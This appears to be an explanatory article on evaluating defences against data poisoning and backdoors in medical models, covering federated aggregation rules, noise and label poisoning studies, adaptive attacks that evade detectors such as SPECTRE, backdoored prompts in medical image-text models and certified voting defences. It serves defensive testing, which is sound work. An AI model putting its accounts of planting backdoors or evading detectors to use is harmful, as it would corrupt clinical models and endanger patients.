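The ground-truth mask for a text test should list each false claim, the document that contains it and the dated guidance that contradicts it. The list will still be incomplete if the original text came from the web, which already contains false medical claims. Someone with medical training should therefore read a sample of the unlisted documents that a filter removes before the tester counts them all as false alarms.

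## Testing defences when hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send only changes to the model, so whoever runs the defence can't open a suspicious X-ray or leaflet to check it. They have to judge each hospital by those changes, which are numbers a radiologist can't interpret. An honest hospital with unusual patients can produce much the same numbers as an attacker.

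### One round with three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train the pneumonia classifier together, each with 3,000 X-rays. One round of training works like this:

1. A central server sends each hospital the same copy of the model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays.
3. Each hospital subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the differences, called its update, to the server.
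4. The server combines the three updates, adds the result to the old model and begins the next round.

Real models have millions of parameters, but suppose this one has two, which start at 2.0 and 1.0. Training changes them by +0.4 and −0.2 at hospital A, +0.5 and −0.1 at hospital B, and +0.3 and −0.3 at hospital C. The standard method, federated averaging, takes the mean of the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records. These three hospitals have the same number of records, so the mean update is +0.4 and −0.2, and the new parameters are 2.4 and 0.8.

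If someone at hospital C flips 500 labels, the server receives only an update partly shaped by them. C could also skip the training and send invented numbers, which is model poisoning. The server cannot distinguish the two. A tester therefore labels a hospital, or its update in a particular round, "malicious", and the ground-truth mask lists which hospitals attacked, when and how. The tester also needs two poisoning rates: the share of hospitals that attack and the share of records that each attacker alters.

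### How a median limits one bad update

A common alternative to averaging is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter separately, the server puts the hospitals' values in order and takes the middle one:

combined change in parameter k = median(change at A, change at B, change at C)

The invented example below gives the changes to the two parameters in three situations. A and B send the same updates each time.

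| Hospital C | Update from C | Average of A, B and C | Median of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with similar patients | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.4, −0.2 | +0.4, −0.2 |
| Malicious | −6.0, +4.5 | −1.7, +1.4 | +0.4, −0.1 |
| Honest, but treats only children | +1.5, −0.9 | +0.8, −0.4 | +0.5, −0.2 |

With averaging, the malicious hospital reverses the direction of both changes, and it could move them as far as it liked by sending bigger numbers. With the median, it still slightly affects the second parameter, but it cannot push the result outside the range of what A and B sent. *FedRAD* (2021) gives a similar example with the outputs of ten models, where four very wrong values raise the average from 3 to 403 but leave the median at 3.

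The protection requires most of the hospitals to be honest. According to *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a rule can be robust in this sense only if there are more than twice as many participants as attackers. A group of three or four hospitals can therefore withstand at most one attacker among them.

If the server weights the median by the number of records, a test needs to account for each hospital's share of the records as well as the number of hospitals. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested a network of six skin-lesion centres, one of which held 53.4% of the training images. The weighted median returned that centre's update every time, so the other five had practically no influence. When the large centre attacked, the server adopted its malicious update in full.

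The last row of the table shows that the median can do harm even when nobody is attacking, because it discards most of what only the children's hospital could learn. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that taking the median can prevent a model from reaching the best solution even if every participant is honest. In its example, half the data belong to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. The median always follows one of the two most common classes, so the model never learns the rest.

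### Brain scans poisoned with noise

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) compared averaging with the median on a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for radiotherapy planning. Centres A, B, C and D contributed 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients and trained the model together for 20 rounds. Centre E, with 23 patients, served only as an outside test.

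The researchers corrupted one centre's scans at a time by blending them with random noise:

poisoned scan = (1 − γ) × original scan + γ × noise

They set γ to 0.1, 0.5 or 1, which is 10%, 50% or 100% noise. The table shows the average error at Centre E in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0.

| Centre with noisy data | Averaging: 10% | Averaging: 50% | Averaging: 100% | Median: 10% | Median: 50% | Median: 100% |
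|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 | 110.6 | 115.5 | 115.2 |
| B | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 | 108.2 | 114.7 | 111.4 |
| C | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 | 108.9 | 119.3 | 124.3 |
| D | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 | 108.5 | 113.6 | 130.6 |

Without poisoning, the error was 107.1 HU with averaging and 108.6 HU with the median. Pure noise from Centre D made the averaged model about seven times worse, but with the median the error never rose by more than 22 HU.

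At 10% noise, the median helped less consistently. Across all the centres tested, it had the lower error in all eight comparisons when the noise was in C's or D's data, but in only three of eight when the noise was in A's or B's. Raggio and colleagues suggest that so little noise may be indistinguishable from the natural differences between centres. A simpler explanation for A and B is that noise at these small centres did hardly any damage, so the median had little to prevent. With 10% noise at B, the averaged model even did slightly better at Centre E than with no noise.

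With pure noise at Centre D, the median model's error at Centre C stayed about 29 HU above its unpoisoned level. Some of that increase could be damage from the attack, and some could come from losing D's good scans, since D had the most patients. The study has no run that leaves out a centre, which would help separate the two effects.

Malkani separated the two by training again without the attacking hospital, much as a tester would when testing data by source. The total loss is then

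total loss = loss from the hospital's absence + damage from the attack

In a network of four heart disease clinics, Cleveland held 41% of the training records. When Cleveland attacked a model that combined the clinics' contributions by median, accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points. Leaving Cleveland out lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, so the median had stopped the attack, and the drop came from losing Cleveland's data. Without this comparison, the defence would have appeared to fail.

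Raggio and colleagues also tested secure aggregation, a form of encryption that gives the server only the sum of the updates. It stopped the server from identifying whose scans a centre had used. They say it complements the median, but they tested the two separately, and a server that receives only the sum can't calculate the median of the individual updates. A hospital that needs both should test a system that combines them.

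### Backdoors in three MedMNIST datasets

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that matches images with text. Five simulated hospitals trained it on small images from three datasets in MedMNIST, a public collection. The datasets cover organs on CT scans, bowel tissue and kidney cells. Most of the paper concerns evasion, but one experiment plants a backdoor during training.

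The researchers compared four training methods. FedAvg is ordinary averaging. FedProx also discourages each hospital's model from moving far from the shared one, FedBN keeps some scaling values local, and FedPer keeps each hospital's final classification layer private. The table shows clean accuracy without and with the attack, then the attack success rate, at the middle of three attack strengths.

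| Method | Organs: clean accuracy | Organs: attack success | Bowel tissue: clean accuracy | Bowel tissue: attack success | Kidney cells: clean accuracy | Kidney cells: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 33.2% | 70.8% | 84.7% → 18.7% | 99.9% | 59.0% → 32.1% | 100.0% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 45.3% | 59.2% | 72.9% → 37.3% | 65.8% | 41.7% → 41.9% | 97.0% |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 35.8% | 0.0% | 75.8% → 82.9% | 11.4% | 46.0% → 32.1% | 100.0% |
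| FedProx | 76.1% → 65.3% | 41.0% | 75.5% → 76.3% | 56.0% | 46.0% → 43.5% | 99.9% |

The success rates range from 0% to 100%, but both extremes are misleading. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both had a clean accuracy of exactly 32.07% and a success rate of 100% at every attack strength. These results would occur if both models gave the same answer to every image, in which case the trigger had no effect. Measuring the success rate on images without the trigger would show whether this happened.

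The 0% may not be evidence of resistance either. The hospitals in this study trained only the final layer, which FedPer keeps private, so a malicious hospital would have no way to affect the others. The result would then depend on whose layer the researchers tested.

The most convincing backdoor in the table is the one against FedProx on bowel tissue, because the attack worked on more than half the images and clean accuracy hardly changed. With FedAvg, clean accuracy on organ images fell from 90% to 33%, which any hospital would notice. Fime and colleagues do not report the trigger, the poisoning rate or the number of malicious hospitals, so another team could not repeat the test. The paper's two defences are for evasion attacks, and neither was tried against the backdoor.

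### Attack settings fixed before training

In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) divided 569 breast cancer records among ten simulated hospitals. Before training, they fixed the settings for five attacks, with one, two or three malicious hospitals. The label-flipping attack, for example, changed "benign" to "malignant" at a rate of 30%. Their defence removes suspicious updates, then combines the rest with a robust rule such as the median or Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours.

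The main results cover three attacks, with two malicious hospitals in the undefended runs. Accuracy without an attack was 94.2%.

| Attack | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: with defence | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 82% | 92.8% | 48% | 12.0% |
| Manipulated updates | 75% | 91.3% | 65% | 18.2% |
| Backdoor | 84% | 93.1% | 42% | 15.4% |

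Like the specification sheet described earlier, settings fixed in advance stop anyone from adjusting the attack to suit the results and let other researchers run the same attack. However, a test with fixed settings doesn't cover settings the researchers did not choose, or attackers who adapt to the defence.

Labelling the malicious data also cannot help if the results are adjusted afterwards. The paper says that the attack success rates without a defence "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that its detection figures are "expected" scores. The table is therefore better read as an illustration of what the researchers think the defence can do than as a set of ordinary measurements.

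The detection rule gives another reason for doubt. It measures how closely the direction of each hospital's update matches the average update, and flags any hospital whose match is more than two standard deviations below the mean. Fewer than one in five values in any set can be that far below the mean, so the rule can flag at most one of ten hospitals. With two malicious hospitals, its true-positive rate in any round could not exceed 50%, yet the paper reports 90% for label flipping. The 90% figure might be possible if the researchers counted a hospital as caught once the rule had flagged it in any round. A tester with only a few hospitals should check how many of them a threshold can flag before using it.

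### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send arbitrary updates. Malkani's examples include hardware faults, badly calibrated scanners and mismatched labels as well as compromised computers, so a Byzantine participant is not necessarily malicious. Many defences treat any unusual update as suspect. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that the median and similar rules rely heavily on honest participants having similar data, and *FLARE* (2025) warns that they can penalise honest participants with unique or rare data.

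Hospitals rarely have similar data. One may treat only children, another may use an older scanner, and a third may record pneumonia and bronchitis under one code. In *FedRAD*, with no attacker present, two defences blocked some honest participants when data differed greatly between participants, while plain averaging still performed well.

Wrongly labelled data has already turned up in a real hospital network. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. The shared model scored unusually badly on scans from one of them, Site 48, and a small sample from that site contained wrongly drawn outlines. The researchers report no attack, and the errors did not appear to harm the shared model. The low score could equally have come from unusual patients,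 so someone had to look at the images to find the cause. Problems like this one had only a subtle effect on the network's overall score, and the researchers found them after training had finished.

Such errors are common. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), an organiser reviewed 1,201 brain tumour cases from 16 institutions and found major annotation errors in 125 (10.4%), spread across the institutions. A defence that excluded every hospital with bad labels might leave few hospitals to train the model.

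None of the three studies of poisoning included honest but unusual hospitals as a separate control:

- Raggio and colleagues used real centres with different scanners, and ran the median with no poisoning. This is a partial control, but they did not measure how much of each centre's update the median discarded.
- Fime and colleagues gave each simulated hospital a different dominant class. They had no defence that could wrongly exclude one.
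- Alruwaili and Moulahi gave their hospitals different mixes of benign and malignant cases. Taken at face value, their figures for label flipping imply about one false alarm every three rounds, but not which honest hospitals the rule flagged or whether their data were unusual.

### What exclusion costs, and how to test for it

Malkani's experiments come closest to the missing control because they run each defence on real hospital data with every hospital honest. In the heart disease network, the median gave the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients, about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin-lesion network, the largest centre lost about half its influence. How much the median discounted a hospital depended on how far its updates lay from the others, not on its size.

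The median slightly improved average accuracy on heart disease, from 70.9% to 72.8%, but on skin lesions, accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell from 49.6% to 44.3%.

Excluding a hospital entirely can reduce accuracy much more. Malkani trained models without one hospital and tested them on that hospital's own patients. In the worst heart disease result, leaving out the Hungarian hospital lowered accuracy there by 34.4 percentage points, or about 31 fewer correct predictions among its 89 test patients. The worst loss on skin lesions was 42.0 points. These are the largest losses across several ways of combining updates, and a hospital could train its own model instead of using one that excludes it. Still, a defence that excludes an honest hospital by mistake could seriously harm patients.

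A tester can measure this risk by adding one unusual hospital at a time to an otherwise ordinary network, first with no attacker and then with one. The following hospitals would suit a test on chest X-rays:

| Hospital added to the test | Harmful | Deliberate | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats only children, with correct labels | No | No | How much influence it loses, and missed pneumonia in children with and without it |
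| Uses an older scanner, with correct labels | No | No | The same for images from that scanner |
| Records bronchitis as pneumonia | Yes, if the model repeats the error | No | Whether correcting the codes removes the harm |
| Flips pneumonia labels on purpose | Yes, if enough labels change | Yes | How often the defence catches it, and the damage compared with leaving it out |

The "no" entries under "Harmful" are assumptions, which the tester should check by training the model without the hospital concerned. With so few hospitals, each should take a turn as the attacker, as in Malkani's design, because a defence that catches a small typical hospital may fail against a large one. If the defence flags the hospital with the wrong codes, the flag is useful, but the codes should be corrected and the hospital kept in the network.

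## What hand-picked samples cannot show

In the tests described so far, somebody chose the malicious samples and counted how many the defence caught. A hospital that installs the defence needs to know whether it will stop an attack that nobody has carried out yet. The usual argument from one to the other runs as follows:

1. The defence caught these samples.
2. Future attacks will resemble these samples.
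3. The defence will therefore catch future attacks.

A careful experiment can establish that the defence caught the hand-picked samples, but whether future attacks will resemble those samples depends on attackers the tester doesn't know.

Developers make a similar prediction when they expect a classifier to do as well on new patients as on its test set. That is reasonable if the test patients are a random sample of the people the hospital treats, because using a classifier does not change what pneumonia looks like. But an attacker who learns which filter the hospital uses can change the attack.

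Suppose a tester builds 20 backdoors and the filter stops 19 of them. If an attacker picks one of the 20 at random, the filter stops it 95% of the time. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can try all 20 and use the one that gets through, so the filter never stops that attacker. Copies are often easy to get, since about 80% of the backdoor defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed provide source code.

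Not every attacker will go to that trouble. A resentful clerk might flip labels without knowing that a filter exists, and a test with random flips would then be a fair guide to how well the filter works. But no attack on a clinical model has been confirmed, so nobody knows how common careless attackers are compared with careful ones.

### Choosing samples that the defence can already find

The way a tester selects samples can inflate a defence's score, even when the attack is simple. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 X-rays. The tester measures how each one affects accuracy and labels as malicious only the 60 that visibly lower it. The other 40 carry a trigger and have no visible effect on ordinary test images. The tester then runs a defence that also looks for harm to accuracy, and it catches 57 of the 60 and none of the 40. The tester reports a true-positive rate of 57/60, or 95%, when the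 rate across all the poisoned X-rays is 57/100, or 57%.

This kind of selection can also make a better defence look worse. The table below uses invented figures and adds a second filter, which looks for triggers as well as harm. Neither filter removes any clean images.

| | Harm-based filter | Filter that also looks for triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 60 labelled malicious | 57 | 50 |
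| Caught among the 40 left off the list | 0 | 35 |
| Reported true-positive rate | 95% | 83% |
| Actual true-positive rate | 57% | 85% |
| Reported precision | 100% | 59% |
| Actual precision | 100% | 100% |

The second filter catches 28 more poisoned images, but 35 of its catches count as false alarms because the mask is incomplete. Filling in the mask from the record of changes before anyone measures harm would fix this. The tester can still report the 60 and the 40 separately to show what the harm-based filter misses.

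The whole field has a looser kind of circularity, because researchers tend to design defences with well-known attacks in mind and then test them on the same attacks. In the review by Abad and colleagues, the five most-used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, although the review covered work up to 2025. Researchers tested about 73% of the defences on handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

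### The same attack in a different set-up

An attack that works in one laboratory may fail in another. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) recreated the original tests of four clean-label attacks, then changed one feature of the tests at a time. Two of the attacks aimed to make the model misread a single chosen image, and two planted backdoors.

Small changes to the test setup made the attacks much less successful. When the researchers used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do, the success rates of the two single-image attacks fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. One backdoor succeeded 69% of the time on the network its inventors had used, but only 18% of the time on a more widely used one. Flipping the target image from left to right reduced one attack's success rate to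 7%.

The team then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. It limits how far an attacker can change each pixel and uses the same randomly chosen targets for every attack. The table gives each attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with no defence, and includes two newer single-image attacks. In the fine-tuning tests, the developer starts from an existing network and trains only its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other tests, the developer trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

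| Attack | Recreated original test | Fine-tuning, attacker knows the network | Fine-tuning, attacker does not | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26.0% |

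All the benchmark tests use a poisoning rate of 1%, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. Feature collision succeeds only about once in a hundred attempts against a network trained from scratch, so a defence tested in that setting could score almost perfectly by doing nothing. Witches' Brew still succeeded about a quarter of the time against networks trained from scratch, so the first five rows do not show that training from scratch is safe.

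Running few trials also makes the measured success rate imprecise. Some of the original papers ran only 10 to 50 trials per experiment, often with the same pair of classes. If an attack succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials and 5 points with 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests.

Defences are just as sensitive. In 2025, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four kinds of network and three image collections. The table shows three of the defences on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each entry gives the attack success rate after the defence, then clean accuracy, both averaged over attacks and networks.

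| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41% / 54% | 64% / 58% | 80% / 55% | 95% / 47% |
| PDB, which acts during training | 34% / 65% | 37% / 65% | 22% / 62% | 21% / 61% |
| Metasift, which screens data before training | 8% / 13% | 23% / 12% | 48% / 12% | 68% / 9% |

A tester who used only a 0.5% poisoning rate would see a gap of 7 percentage points in attack success between spectral signatures and PDB. At 20%, the gap is about 75 points. Attack success against spectral signatures may have risen partly because the attacks work better with more poison, but PDB faced the same attacks. Metasift ruined the classifier on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet's larger photographs, where it cut attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy at roughly 66–80%. PDB failed altogether on ImageNet.

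The researchers ran every defence with its default settings, so tuning might have improved several of these results. A hospital that installs a defence without tuning it would also be using the default settings. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied noticeably for more than half of the defences.

### Attackers who know the defence

The clearest early evidence on adaptive attacks comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The researchers tested five defences that discard unusual training items, and none of the existing attacks they tried got past them. They then designed attacks to evade these defences. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that judged whether film reviews were favourable from 12% to 29%.

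Two findings by Koh and colleagues matter when choosing test samples. Poisoned items can look normal individually, and the trained model can fit them well. Filters that remove items with unlikely labels, such as the one Müller and colleagues later tested on breast cancer data, can therefore miss them. The experiments used simple linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, so the results describe a worst case for simple models. Koh and colleagues concluded that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

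Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, did the same for detectors that rely on poisoned and clean images producing separate groups of activations. Two of the four detectors were spectral signatures and activation clustering, which Tamang later tested on chest X-rays. Each attack normally used 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to teach the network the backdoor. One of the six known attacks was clean-label. The table gives the share of the backdoor images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

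| Detector | Six known attacks | Adaptive attack A | Adaptive attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE would have looked close to perfect in any test built from the six known attacks. But after SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers retrained the network, attack A still succeeded 69% of the time and attack B 95% of the time.

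Evading the detectors made Attack A less effective. With no defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack on which it was based. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect as the number of falsely labelled images approached 1,000, so even a detector that can be evaded may limit how much poison an attacker can use. The activations of clean and poisoned images still differed slightly in these attacks, and a better detector might separate them. Khaddaj and colleagues had a more general reason to doubt detectors, which is that every detector needs some assumption that an informed attacker can try to break.

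More recent work has not removed the problem. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks weaken several detectors that examine inputs one at a time, and proposes a defence against such attacks. Researchers now test for adaptation more often, but far from always. Abad and colleagues write in the introduction to their review that defences are "almost never" tested against informed attackers, but by their own count, which is the better guide, about 58% were. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

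Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) provide a medical example, although it concerns evasion and not poisoning. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, they examined five published defences against scans altered after training. They first repeated the attacks from the original papers and obtained similar results, then adapted the attacks to each defence while keeping the changes to the scans equally small. The table gives the accuracy of the defended classifiers.

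| Defence and images | Unaltered scans | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activations, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several networks, lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra network layers, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Detector with specially trained network, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
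| Detector with specially trained network, retinal scans | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

For two of the defences, Levy and colleagues had to use a different network because the published version performed poorly on their data, so those results apply more to the idea behind the defence than to the exact product. The lesson still applies to testing defences against poisoning. A tester who reported only the original attack would have called the first defence 90% accurate under attack, but a different attack of the same strength would have reduced its accuracy to 4%.

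The paper recommends securing the hospital's image network and using digital signatures, which reveal changes made to a scan after it is signed. Neither measure requires guessing what the next attack will look like. In training data, a signature would reveal a square drawn on an archived X-ray, but not a marker placed beside the patient or a false diagnosis in a separate record.

### From one medical model to another

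Hospitals also need to know whether a result for one model applies to theirs. *BAPLe++* examines this question for backdoors in four medical foundation models that match images with text. Developers adapt these models by learning a "prompt", a small set of numbers that goes into the text side of the model while the rest stays fixed. Prompts are easy to share, so a hospital might download one that already contains a backdoor.

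The researchers learned a backdoored prompt and its trigger on one model and used both, unchanged, on another. The attack's success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points when they moved it from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, two models tested on chest X-rays, but the attack weakened considerably in the other direction. Between two models for tissue images, the result depended mainly on the dataset. A hospital using BioMedCLIP therefore can't safely assume that a backdoor built for another model won't affect it.

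A defence's protection also transfers unevenly. The researchers' own defence learns a new prompt from a small set of clean images and keeps it different from the suspect prompt. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this defence, averaged over every possible target diagnosis.

| Dataset | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | MedCLIP: 99.6% → 5.1% | BioMedCLIP: 100.0% → 54.4% |
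| Pneumonia X-rays | MedCLIP: 99.5% → 33.4% | BioMedCLIP: 99.9% → 30.8% |
| Bowel tissue | PLIP: 98.2% → 21.2% | QuiltNet: 95.5% → 66.6% |

On the COVID-19 images, testing only MedCLIP would have made the repair look almost completely effective, but more than half of the attacks on BioMedCLIP still worked. Some of the attacks counted as successful after the repair were probably ordinary mistakes, because BioMedCLIP also misread about 42% of unaltered pneumonia X-rays. The study gives no attack success rate for a prompt trained without poison for comparison. Ordinary mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the COVID-19 results, since BioMedCLIP misread only 17% of the unaltered COVID-19 images.

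Images with the trigger did not form a single cluster. The researchers suggest that detectors looking only at image activations may therefore be less effective here, but they did not test one. They also left adaptive attacks to future work, so the 5.1% applies only to an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

### What fixed samples are still good for

Hand-picked samples are still useful because a single failure can refute a claim of protection, even though many successes cannot prove one. If a manufacturer says that a filter stops backdoors and a plain bright square gets through, the claim is false. Simple attacks are therefore worth including even when a tester has harder ones. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, a well-known visible-patch attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against a defence based on clustering.

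Fixed samples also make comparisons fair. If two filters are tested on the same 250 poisoned X-rays, their scores can't differ because one was given an easier attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark for this purpose, after finding that earlier papers had compared attacks under different limits.

The same samples can catch regressions, which are faults introduced by a change to the software. Suppose a filter caught 240 of 250 planted X-rays last year and catches 150 after an update. A tester can tell that something has gone wrong without predicting what future attackers will do. However, developers gradually tune their defence to a fixed set of samples, which is a weakness of this kind of test. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some samples secret and replacing them from time to time.

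Testers can better estimate how a filter handles unseen attacks by holding back whole families of attacks. They might set the filter's thresholds using visible patches and flipped labels, then test it on triggers spread across the image, which nobody used during development. They repeat this for each family, and the worst result matters more than the average. Holding back a random tenth of the samples from every family would be a much weaker test, because the same triggers would already have been used in development. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend testing attacks that are hidden in different ways, instead of many attacks with the same properties.

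The results from Qi and colleagues show the limit of this method. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six quite different attacks. Holding back any one of those attacks would probably have produced an excellent score, but the detector still failed against someone who set out to evade it. A test of a security product therefore needs both held-back attack families and an attempt to break the defence by people who know how it works and, preferably, did not build it.

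An attempt to defeat the filter has to be reported differently from a detection rate. A useful entry in a test report would record who made the attempt, what they had access to, how long they spent, what they tried, and how often their best attack succeeded. For example, two people might have spent three weeks with the filter's source code and the training images. If they failed, the result would show only that those two people could not defeat the filter in three weeks. With these details, a reader can judge whether a likely attacker would have more time or knowledge.

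### Defences with a guarantee

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by proving that no attack below a certain size can succeed. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) justifies this approach, in response to the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, on the grounds that attacks may depend heavily on the set-up but still succeed in many cases, and that somebody may invent stronger ones.

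The basic method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Applied to X-rays, it has three steps:

1. Assign each training X-ray to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on that X-ray alone, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each new patient's X-ray and report the diagnosis with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training X-ray changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. For each patient, the number of changes that cannot alter the diagnosis, called the certificate, is therefore

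certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

A rule for breaking ties can reduce the lead by one before the division. Suppose 10,000 X-rays go into 25 groups of about 400:

| Votes for pneumonia and normal | Lead | X-rays an attacker can add or remove without effect | X-rays an attacker can alter without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 0 | 25 | 12 | 6 |
| 18 and 7 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
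| 13 and 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, five changes could at worst make the vote 13 to 12, still in favour of pneumonia, but a sixth could reverse it. Altering an X-ray counts as two changes, removing one image and adding another, because the altered version may land in a different group.

The guarantee covers every attack of that size, including ones that nobody has thought of. It also means that if the hospital's data are already poisoned, but by no more changes than the certificate allows, the diagnosis is the same as the clean data would have produced, even if the hospital does not know which images are bad.

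#### What the certificate assumes

The certificate holds only if the attacker stays within the limit, and the method cannot detect whether the attacker has exceeded it. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds and a fixed image order, so that the same group of X-rays always produces the same model. If all 25 models start from one network that somebody else trained, the certificate does not cover poison in that network, which could affect every vote.

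*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes a further condition for backdoors. The guarantee helps only if the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training data. The certificate guarantees that an X-ray with a bright square gets the same diagnosis as it would from models trained on clean data, but that diagnosis may be wrong if the square covers the diseased part of the lung.

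A certificate measures how stable a prediction is, not whether it is correct. If doctors have long missed faint pneumonia in one group of patients, all 25 models may learn to miss it too, in which case the method will give the wrong answer its largest certificate.

#### What the certificate costs

More groups allow larger certificates but leave each model with less training data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column shows the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

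| Data and type of attack | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, images added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
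| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Nine changes are very few in a training set of 50,000. The results for flipped labels are much better because every model can learn general visual features from all the images without their labels. The guarantee for flipped labels assumes that nobody has altered the images, so it does not cover an attacker who adds a trigger to them.

This falls far short of what a hospital would want in the bright-square example, where 250 of 10,000 X-rays are altered. Those alterations count as 500 changes. A certificate of 500 requires a lead of at least 1,000 votes, which takes at least 1,000 models even if they all agree. With 1,000 models, each would be trained on about ten X-rays. Rare diseases are harder still, because 40 images of one disease split among 25 models would give each model only one or two examples.

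Better engineering may not remove this drawback. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the amount of poison any defence can tolerate is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples a model needs to learn the task. If this is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and guarantees will always be small for tasks that need many examples per model.

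The original certificate for flipped labels makes the worst-case assumption that one flipped label is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves the guarantee by calculating how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3. Three votes would have to change to reverse the result, so the original certificate covers two flips. If each model can be shown to need at least 15 flips before it changes its vote, the attacker needs at least 45, and the certificate rises to 44.

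On CIFAR-10, the new method with ten models certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than the older one with 1,000. It therefore takes much less computation, but the main results assume idealised, infinitely wide networks and cover only labels. For records linked in a graph, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that sparse data allowed only about ten groups when an attacker could change both labels and links, which left hardly any usable guarantee against even one change.

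Voting may still help against attacks larger than the certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested voting on language models after manipulating 10% of the examples that taught them which answers people prefer. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against a vote of 20. Across all six comparisons, it succeeded against the vote less than 3% of the time. The certificate does not explain this result, because a simple vote of 20 models can be certified against at most ten changes, far fewer than 10% of a large dataset. The comparisons used one existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.
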